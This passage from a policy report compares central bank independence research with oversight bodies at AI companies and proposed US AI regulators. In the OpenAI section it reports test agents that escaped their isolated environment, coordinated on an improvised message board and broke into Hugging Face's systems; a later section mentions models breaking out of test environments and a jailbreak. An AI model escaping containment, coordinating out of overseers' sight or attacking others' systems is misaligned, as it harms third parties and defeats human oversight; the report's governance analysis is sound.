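### Whether independence is the cause

Inflation can also weaken independence, which would produce the same correlation. Governors may lose their jobs because prices are rising fast, and a bank that has failed to control inflation has less authority to resist ministers. Cukierman and colleagues tested for this by comparing each period of roughly a decade with the next. They found what they describe as a vicious circle, in which high turnover of governors in one period predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted higher turnover.

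In the mid-1990s, Adam Posen raised a different objection, that a politically strong financial sector may get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Banks and other financial firms usually dislike inflation because it reduces the value of the money borrowers repay. If Posen is right, copying a central bank independence law without the financial sector's support would achieve little. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists a similar argument among the main criticisms of the inflation studies.

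Japan fits Posen's view fairly well. In the 1980s its central bank had one of the lowest scores for legal independence in the industrial world, 0.18, but inflation was only 3%. Cukierman and colleagues attribute the low inflation to a finance ministry that strongly opposed inflation and had great influence over the bank.

Researchers have since used better methods to separate cause from effect. According to Nagel, most still find that independence lowers inflation, though often by less than the early studies found. One of the newer studies, published in 2021, found that inflation in advanced economies tended to fall after reforms, and did not find that lower inflation led to reforms. Nagel runs a central bank and wants it to stay independent, but he cites the studies that found weak or contradictory results in his footnotes.

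These bodies probably resist political pressure partly because they are independent and partly because they have public support. Posen's argument is therefore more worrying for an AI auditor than for a central bank. Banks and savers notice inflation and can lobby against it, but people whose messages the FBI has wrongly searched usually never find out. The auditor's natural supporters may be civil liberties groups and opposition politicians. Both have far less money than the financial industry, and the politicians may change their minds when they win office.

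### How often governments apply pressure

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, the economist Carola Binder measured pressure directly by searching two sets of regular country reports for signs that governments were interfering with any of 118 central banks. For each quarter, Binder recorded whether the reports mentioned pressure and whether the bank was resisting or giving in.

Since 2010, 39% of the central banks in the data had reportedly faced political pressure at least once. In over 90% of cases, the government wanted easier monetary policy, which usually means lower interest rates. The share of banks reportedly under pressure averaged a little over 5% per quarter and reached 14% in early 2019, the last quarter covered. Binder (2021), the published version, gives an average of about 10% per year.

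Binder found no overall relationship between political pressure and the indices of legal independence, though in lower-income countries, banks with stronger legal protection faced slightly less pressure. Pressure was less common in democracies and in countries with more checks on the executive. Pressure was also associated with higher inflation, but legal independence was not associated with lower inflation.

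Binder infers that statutes don't seem to protect central banks from interference, but this may be too pessimistic. A minister who can order a rate cut doesn't need to demand one publicly, so a good law might lead ministers to replace private orders with public demands. Because the reports miss anything that stays private, the data would then show plenty of pressure on a well-protected bank and none on one that follows private orders.

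Populist leaders press central banks more often than other leaders do, and they seem to get more from it. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) combines Binder's data with ratings of leaders' speeches for 32 central banks, and finds pressure about twice as common under populist leaders. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* argues that a populist government willing to fight in public can often win concessions without changing the law. In its data, interest rates fell and inflation rose after populist governments pressed their central banks in public, but not after other governments did.

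Overrides and publication duties work by making interference embarrassing, so they would not deter a government that wants its supporters to see it attacking an AI auditor.

### Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns

Political pressure and inflation may go together only because governments complain more when prices and interest rates are already high. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, tried to address this problem by using the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016. The schedules record more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, lasting 53 minutes on average. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts and Bill Clinton had 6.

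Most contacts between presidents and the Federal Reserve are probably innocent, since a president may just want advice during a recession. So Drechsel relied on one period when the motive is well documented. Nixon wanted a strong economy before the 1972 election and pressed Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair and a personal friend, to ease monetary policy. The two were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

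Drechsel uses a statistical model to look for moments when contacts increased, interest rates fell and prices rose together, beyond what earlier economic conditions would predict. The model also assumes that political pressure was the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971. Drechsel estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point at first and left prices about 4% higher several years later. Pressing half as hard as Nixon did for six months would raise prices by about 7% over a decade, or roughly 0.7% a year.

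The president gains very little from pressuring the central bank. Drechsel found no clear increase in economic output and no fall in unemployment. An ordinary interest rate cut stimulates the economy for a while, but visible political pressure also makes people expect more inflation, which may cancel the benefit.

The method counts something as pressure only if prices rise at first, so the estimates can't show that pressure raises prices, only how large and lasting the increase is. They also depend heavily on one president, but Drechsel got similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s. A general inflationary shock in 1971 produced only a brief rise in prices, so the long-lasting effect probably doesn't come from other events that year.

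Burns had the same legal protection that the Federal Reserve has today. Nixon did not dismiss him, and most accounts agree that he gave in anyway. Cukierman and colleagues use Burns to illustrate why a government might choose a governor with a reputation for independence, because people trust the new governor for a while and the government can use up that trust. John Cochrane argues that independence achieves little if the official shares the government's wishes. An AI auditor's director who admired the president, for example, could approve a doctored update without being threatened with dismissal.

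### The campaign against the Federal Reserve

President Trump began pressing the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates soon after he returned to office in 2025, partly because they would reduce the cost of the government's debt. Kohn thinks the threat to the Fed's independence was the greatest since 1951, when the Treasury agreed to stop requiring the Fed to hold down the government's borrowing costs.

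The president first attacked the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, in public, and in August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors. In January 2026 Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the bank with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about renovating the bank's headquarters. Powell said the real reason was the bank's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished.

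Kohn praises Powell's response. Powell ignored the insults for as long as he could and spoke out only when the legal system became part of the attack, which rallied support for him. He remained chair until Kevin Warsh replaced him in May 2026.

The bank cut its main interest rate three times in late 2025, by a total of three-quarters of a percentage point. That was much less than the president wanted, and the bank gave a weakening job market as its main reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the pressure influenced the decisions even slightly, because several officials would have had good economic reasons for the same votes.

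Warsh's appointment was a clearer test, since the president had chosen him and wanted lower rates. Kuttner's *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady* (2026) reports that the bank's interest rate committee rejected a cut by 12 votes to none in June 2026. Two weeks later, Warsh said that the bank would remain independent and bring inflation down. ABC News interpreted this as ruling out the cuts Trump sought (*Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026). By September, Raw Story was relaying an economics columnist's warning that the president might turn on Warsh as well (*'Ominous' signs that Trump is gearing up to detonate on own appointee*, 2026).

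So far, the campaign has not given the president control of interest rates. But the vote was unanimous, which suggests that the decision was fairly easy, because inflation was already too high. A decision where some members could honestly vote either way would reveal more about how much the pressure matters.

Economists also disagree about who deserves the credit. In the May 2026 slides *Political Foundations of Central Bank Independence*, Richardson concludes that the system "worked as designed" and that the governors did their jobs while the Senate and the Supreme Court did little. The Court did more a month later, when it kept Cook in office. Kohn is more worried about Congress. He says members of both parties generally understand why the bank should be independent, but many Republicans seem reluctant to challenge the president. If the outcome depended mainly on the governors' determination,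 it could change as the president appoints more governors.

Financial markets may have helped too. Nagel describes a study in which Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, two economists at his bank, examined how markets moved around Trump's social media posts and press reports about the Federal Reserve. When pressure increased, investors expected lower interest rates, which would normally push share prices up. Instead, shares and the dollar fell and gold rose. Frankovic and Karau think investors were worried about American institutions in general. Unlike Drechsel, they found no rise in expected inflation, although that effect took a long time to appear in Drechsel's data.

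### Regulators and party appointments

Regulators are harder to study than central banks because they have no single result like inflation to measure. Researchers therefore mostly look at who gets the top jobs and how long they keep them. In 2002, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the central bank index for European regulators, scoring the position of each agency's head and board, its relations with the government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers.

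In 2013, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used an index of legal independence to test whether the law affects how independent agencies are in practice. They judged the independence of Western European regulators by the appointment records of their chief executives, assuming that a politically exposed agency tends to change its head when the government changes. By this measure, agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent, as were agencies in countries with a stronger rule of law and in countries where more parties or institutions had to agree before a law could change.

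Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found in 2016 that the more independent a regulator was in law, the more likely the government was to appoint people with ties to its own parties. His data covered more than 700 senior appointments to over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013.

The two findings fit together quite well. Ministers who can dismiss an agency's head at any time can risk appointing a neutral expert, but if the head will be safe for six years, they have one chance to influence the agency and will want somebody they trust. The law may still protect appointees in office, including from the next government, but it also makes the power to choose them more valuable.

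Central banks show signs of the same shift. Nagel cites a 2025 study by Vasso Ioannidou and co-authors, who argue that governments have made more political appointments of central bank governors since 1980, even as laws gave the banks more protection. They find that such appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation. This would help explain why political pressure persists even though scores on the legal indices have risen so much.

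A party tie does not prove that an appointee will take orders. Warsh was the president's choice and voted against him within weeks, and some regulators probably have party ties because most experts in a small country do. Ennser-Jedenastik's data cover who got the jobs but not what they decided. Still, a government that could not dismiss an AI auditor's board would have a strong reason to fill it with allies, so protection against dismissal would be much less effective without some limit on who may appoint its members.

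### Which protections have evidence behind them

The inflation studies offer little evidence for protecting officials from dismissal, though they are often cited in support of it. When Cukierman and colleagues tested the parts of their index separately, the limits on lending accounted for the whole result in industrial countries. The scores for the central bank head's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant.

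This evidence suggests that a specific ban on what politicians want most can be more effective than general independence. A rule that the central bank may not lend to the government is easy to understand, and outsiders can check whether the bank has broken it. An operator body could have similar rules, such as a ban on giving the audited agency a private copy of the model's weights. The evidence doesn't prove that job protection is useless, however. The sample was small, the dismissal scores were crude, and a lending limit might achieve little if the government could dismiss anyone who enforced it.

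The evidence is stronger that bodies can behave differently from what their legal protection would suggest, because the examples come from different countries and periods and researchers measured them in different ways. They include the rapid turnover of central bank governors in Argentina, Burns giving in to political pressure, and party appointments in Europe. There is also fairly strong evidence that courts and other limits on the executive affect whether the law works, since Acemoglu and his co-authors, Binder, and Hanretty and Koop all found signs of this in separate data.

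Much less is known about the effects of individual devices such as staggered terms or a protected budget. Governments usually adopt several at once, and the indices add them together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The case for each rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on particular episodes, such as Fannie Mae's attempt to use the budget against its regulator.

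## Insulated bodies at AI companies

Several AI companies have set up insulated bodies to oversee their models or products. These bodies face pressure mostly from investors, staff and chief executives. They resemble an operator body more closely than a central bank does, because some have a say over the training and release of AI models. But they are young, and the best-known attempt to use such powers against a chief executive failed within days.

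### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control and investors could not vote its members out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not have to show cause, and nobody above it could overrule the decision.

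Four days after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI agreed to take him back. By then more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman kept a seat. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore can't show whether a board could have stopped a dangerous model, but it does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive may give a board little control over a company.

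### Why the board's legal authority was not enough

The board legally controlled the company, but most of what made OpenAI valuable could leave. OpenAI depended on its researchers' skills, Microsoft's computers, and future funding that investors had not yet provided. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI could not have kept its researchers from moving to Microsoft together. Microsoft also had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the researchers could have continued similar work there.

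Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Many were probably loyal to Altman anyway. They would have lost fairly little by leaving, while the board could have ended up controlling a company with almost no staff.

OpenAI's directors made their position worse by giving few details of what Altman had done, which left employees little reason to side with them. By contrast, when the Justice Department threatened Jerome Powell in 2026, he explained publicly why he thought it was doing so and gained support.

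A central bank is much less exposed to a walkout. If all the Federal Reserve's economists resigned, no company could hire them and start setting American interest rates. An AI auditor's board would be somewhere in between. A statute could give it the sole right to read the FBI's search records, a right that departing engineers could not take with them. But if only the supplier's engineers knew how to update the model, they could make the same threat as OpenAI's staff. A board that held the weights, the training data and good records of how the engineers had trained the model could at least hire replacements.

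### OpenAI since the 2025 reorganisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Investors gained from the change because, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, profits above 100 times what they originally held would have gone to the nonprofit under the old structure.

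The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's reorganisation with conditions. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further conditions, including advance notice to the attorney general of significant changes in governance. OpenAI must therefore answer to two outside officials whose jobs do not depend on its staff or investors.

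The committee has already used its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the reorganisation, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if staff and investors stood to lose billions from a delay.

The committee's role in a more serious case is unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server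 on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warning signs.

All of this happened before OpenAI released the models, so a committee that mainly approves releases could have acted too late even if it had done its job well. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The directors probably rely on the company to tell them when something is wrong. An AI auditor's board would need both a vote on finished updates and its own engineers to monitor training and testing.

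The foundation that oversees OpenAI's business also shares most of its directors with the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on both boards. OpenAI then appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the foundation's board, with only a non-voting observer's role at the company. Delaware had given OpenAI a year to add a second foundation director who was not on the company's board.

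The foundation does not depend on a yearly budget vote, but its wealth creates another conflict by giving it a financial reason to be lenient with the company it oversees. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a long delay to a profitable model could reduce the money it has for charity. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax their conditions because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

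### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity in the company. The trust has five seats, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, took one of them in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The company's seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose a majority of the board.

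The trustees serve one-year terms, far shorter than a central banker's. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trustees elect their own successors. The main danger of a short term is that the company could punish a trustee by refusing to reappoint them, and this arrangement prevents that, although the other trustees could still do so. The arrangement also relies heavily on the first trustees, whom the founders helped to choose. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

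The trust has a majority of four seats out of seven, but it does not fully control one of them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval when the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide by a vote. If the committee objects, the trust can be sure of only three seats. Many of the employees have a financial interest in the company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

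The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026. The board still had a vacancy in late October, when the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie.

For years, outsiders could only guess how shareholders might override Anthropic's trust. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end it. The company's charter did not include this power, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic released the agreement with its October filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have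 left.

Few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that share throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce it. If all of them ignored a breach, only a very large investor could take them to court. European law handles this problem better because either a dismissed central bank governor or the European Central Bank's Governing Council can sue.

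Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, but the trust's direct powers seem fairly narrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior official normally judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The trust and the board must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' systems. This veto is useful because a company under competitive pressure is especially likely to make that argument.

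The trust does not appear to have removed a director or openly opposed the founders, so nobody knows how it would fare in a dispute like OpenAI's.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board doesn't supervise the training of AI models, but its members have some of the strongest formal protections at any technology company. They can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees who manage the board's money can remove a member for breaking its code of conduct, but not for how they decide a case.

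Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money it has handed over if it dislikes a ruling. But the board spends that money on running costs and will eventually need more, which Meta can decide whether to provide. An endowment whose returns covered these costs would protect the board better.

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 policy recommendations. Meta does not have to follow the recommendations, but by the board's own count it has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. That figure probably overstates the board's influence,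 because Meta may leave out the most important part of a recommendation it partly adopts, and the board may avoid proposing things Meta would never accept.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful content. Meta's Oversight Board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them. The board's remit has grown since then, and in January 2026 it took its first case about Meta permanently disabling a user's account. However, it still mostly rules on individual cases. An AI auditor's board with similar powers could declare that one FBI search broke the rules, but it could not stop an update that made the auditor ignore all such searches.

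| Feature | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The foundation's board | The existing trustees | The trustees who manage its money, usually on the board's proposal |
| Term and removal | The foundation's board can change the membership | One year; trustees elect successors | Three years; removal only for breaking the code of conduct |
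| Money | Staff and resources from the company | No equity in the company | A trust that Meta pays into |
| Binding power | Can halt a model's release | Elects and removes most directors; must approve some risk reports | Decides individual cases |
| What the public sees | Few details of its decisions | The trust agreement, since October 2026 | Full decisions with reasons |

### LawZero

LawZero builds an AI safeguard itself instead of overseeing a company. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 as a nonprofit to insulate it from commercial and government pressure. Its main project, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely another AI system's planned action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. Scientist AI could therefore be part of a protective AI system, with LawZero as the operator.

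LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In January 2026 it announced a board of directors chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation.

LawZero has no shareholders to demand profits, but it depends on its donors. If it had invested the whole $30 million in donations and spent 4% a year, it would have had $1.2 million annually, far too little to train large models. It therefore has to spend its donations and ask for more. Donors may also have interests in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a good reason to apply conflict rules to an operator body's funders as well as its staff, though it doesn't show that any donor has tried to influence LawZero.

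LawZero's staff can also leave for better-paid jobs, as OpenAI's could. LawZero has no legal power to make anyone use its safeguard, so a company that found Scientist AI too strict could choose another system.

### Proposals for stronger protection

Caputo wants AI companies to protect their safety staff as well as their boards. At OpenAI in 2024, a preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who changed every year and had no protection against dismissal. If the group decided that a risk wasn't serious, the board might not learn enough about it to disagree.

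Caputo would have the board approve appointments to these teams, protect their members from removal and let them report to it directly. The teams would have separate funding. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. He still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that unusual structures such as OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust can restrain the profit motive. By Caputo's account, Tallarita argues that an internal safety team will not last unless the company's basic structure contains a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo thinks events at OpenAI seem to support this, since almost half of its AI safety researchers left after the company replaced its board.

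Tallarita's doubt is most convincing for major conflicts over money. In 2023 the directors could already dismiss the chief executive, and stronger job protection would not have kept the staff from leaving. Caputo's plan would probably be more useful for routine problems, such as a manager who wants to play down a bad test result. Such problems may well be more common, and a board can't act on a result it never learns about.

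Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to create independent bodies that rule on specific decisions. They list these minimum requirements:

- Funding that the company cannot take back.
- Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.
- Members from different parts of the world.
- Published decisions with reasons.
- A defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change.
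- A clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

This list closely follows the design of their own board, which they have an interest in presenting as a model. Most of the requirements also make sense for an operator body, but the list leaves out access to the AI system. A well-funded body whose members had secure posts could still approve a doctored update if the company controlled what the body's experts could inspect.

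Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It argues that Anthropic's published principles for Claude do not bind the company, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces them and can change them at will. It proposes an outside board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay a release for 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. The petition is a clever addition because staff who know about a danger could use their influence to support the overseers, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's staff used theirs against the company's board.

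The power to delay a launch is much less useful if the company can't afford to wait. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief, before approving a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, staff pay and promises to customers. An operator body could ask its supplier the same question before signing a contract. It could also agree to cover some of the supplier's costs during a delay, though it would have to exclude delays caused by the supplier's careless work.

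## Public oversight of AI after the 2026 removal rulings

AI companies designed the bodies that oversee them, and those bodies still get most of their information from the companies. A public agency could demand that information by law. The usual American proposal was an agency like the FTC, led by commissioners whom the president could not fire over policy disagreements.

### The body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed

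In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for regulating AI. It would have required companies developing advanced general-purpose models to register with an "independent oversight body", which would run a licensing system and could audit applicants. The body's staff would have had to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, writes that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed such a body before Congress that year.

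The *Slaughter* ruling removes this body's main protection, because granting and refusing licences is an executive power much like the FTC's. Congress could still create the body and give it several members, staggered terms and conflict rules. But the president could dismiss a commissioner for refusing a licence to a friendly company or granting one to a company he disliked.

Solender (2026) reported in September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

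### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

About two weeks before the ruling, the government gave an example of direct political control of AI. Anthropic had launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a two-month limited release during which it briefed and consulted the government. Three days after the launch, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national anywhere in the world. Anthropic had to cut off all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which ones were foreign.

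The government had some reason to worry. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the wide release of tools that can help with cyberattacks is a legitimate concern. Events since then have strengthened that concern. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

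The specific grounds for the order are harder to establish. An unsigned reader's comment under Freedman's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, an opinion article about the *Slaughter* ruling, summarises both sides, though it is weak evidence of what either said. According to the commenter, the Commerce Department acted on a single reported jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The commenter writes that the administration said Anthropic had refused a safety request, that Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that they never settled the disagreement in public.

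According to Anthropic, the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Within days a large group of cybersecurity experts argued that the government had harmed cybersecurity without a compelling reason. Wilf-Townsend also objects that the government had published no standards and seemed to single out one company when its competitors might have posed similar risks.

In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Defense Department's contract terms. The government usually reserves that label for foreign entities, and a federal court blocked the designation. This earlier dispute is a reason to suspect that the June order was retaliation, but it doesn't prove it, since an official with an honest security concern might have issued the same order.

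A similar order could disable a protective AI system without mentioning it. If an AI auditor of FBI searches had relied on Anthropic's servers to run Fable 5, it would have stopped working that weekend, even if its board members were secure in their posts. An operator with its own copy of the weights would be less exposed to such an order.

### Three bills and one department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress as of 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary issued the June order.

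| Feature | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the companies | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over models | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
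| Status | A bipartisan bill from July and a later revision by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December | A discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses one line of its definitions to create the head of its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who "shall be appointed by the Secretary". Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need the Senate's approval. The bill sets no term and no limits on dismissal, so the Commerce Secretary could replace the under secretary at any time. A fixed term would give the heads of the other two regulators little more security, because *Slaughter* would probably let the president dismiss any official with the power to block a product.

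The under secretary would also have little independent funding. The July text lets the office charge large AI developers only what it costs to register them, so its other work would depend on yearly appropriations. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre.

The under secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, license the private verifiers and receive reports of serious incidents. The office could also raise the size thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, but under the July text it could not lower them below their starting level. An under secretary who wanted to help a particular company could therefore try to exempt it by raising a threshold for all companies, though the office would have to publish its reasons.

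The July bill does more to limit how officials use their power than to protect the officials. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but under several conditions:

- The order must state its basis, what it restricts and what would end it.
- A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
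- The company can demand a fast hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Congress receives a copy of every order.

These conditions would probably survive *Slaughter*, since the president could still dismiss the secretary at will. They would also have improved on the June order, whose reasons the public never learned. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary might be able to avoid the procedure by citing a different ground, such as export control.

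The SAFE AI Act would give the regulator the most power. The regulator's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary, a political appointee, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

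Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's permission for each release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. But a licensing system also lets the government withhold permission from a company it dislikes, whoever does the monitoring.

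None of the three seems close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help, but the president could veto what they pass.

Industry is also trying to shape the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic has more reason than any other company to fear arbitrary orders, but it also has a commercial interest in limiting justified ones.

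### Separating measurement from decisions

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, thinks lawmakers should stop trying to insulate political decisions and "insulate the facts instead". He would insulate the technical work of measuring what an AI system can do, and leave elected governments to make the political decisions about how much risk to accept and whether to fine a company or halt a model.

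Under Freedman's plan, the Commerce Department's testing centre would set measurement standards, run its own evaluations and publish the results. Accredited private testers, called independent verification organisations, would do much of the testing and report to the centre. They would compete to find risks and affordable fixes, and would have to stay independent to keep their accreditation. Freedman expects their work to build up a shared account of the facts that no single administration could easily distort. The protection would come from "earned credibility", which a court can't strike down.

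Freedman has an interest in this solution, since Fathom promotes such organisations. According to Capitol Releases, Freedman has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would create a market for them. The article also overstates the weakness of legal protection when it calls it "real on paper only". Lisa Cook still has her job at the Federal Reserve largely because the courts enforced that protection.

Congress may still be able to pass a law protecting testers from removal, since *Slaughter* left some room for bodies that only investigate and report. A public testing body that answered to Congress could then be credible and have members with secure tenure, as long as it never approved or banned a model.

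The testing centre at the core of the plan has lost some of its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The lack of publications may be the bigger problem, because the plan relies on credibility and outsiders cannot trust unpublished results.

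An AI auditor of secret surveillance would have this problem permanently. Outside experts can try to reproduce a test of a commercial chatbot, but they couldn't repeat a test that used classified search records. The people who test the auditor would have to earn the trust of a small group of judges and legislators with security clearances, and the public would have to trust that group.

### Who chooses the private testers

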